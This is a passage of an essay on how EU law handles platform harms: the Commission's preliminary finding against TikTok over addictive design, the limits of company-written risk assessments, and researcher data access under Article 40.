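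The law doesn't require a single event or an identifiable victim, so it covers a feed that makes millions of people lose a little sleep. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law through addictive design. It said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. Most dashboards would count both as engagement. The finding isn't final and TikTok can contest it, but the Commission was at least treating a high success metric as possible evidence of harm.

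The weakness is that each company writes its own assessment. Outside auditors check it, and the company can remove confidential information before publishing it. A company that wants to find few problems can define its risks narrowly and choose measures that make it look good, as Facebook did with its proactive rate for hate speech.

Article 40 provides a partial check by giving approved researchers access to a platform's internal data. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply through a national regulator, which can require the platform to provide the data they need to study systemic risks. The Commission's detailed rules mention A/B test results as an example. Researchers could therefore ask what happened to night-time use when a platform changed its ranking, without waiting for a whistleblower or a lawsuit.

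Researchers still have to know what to ask for, and the platform can ask to change a request if it doesn't have the data or if disclosure would endanger trade secrets or security. If the platform has never asked users how they sleep, researchers will have to run their own survey. These rules don't cover lenders, hospitals or insurers, so researchers who want to study the people those institutions refuse still need the institutions' cooperation, another law or a court order.
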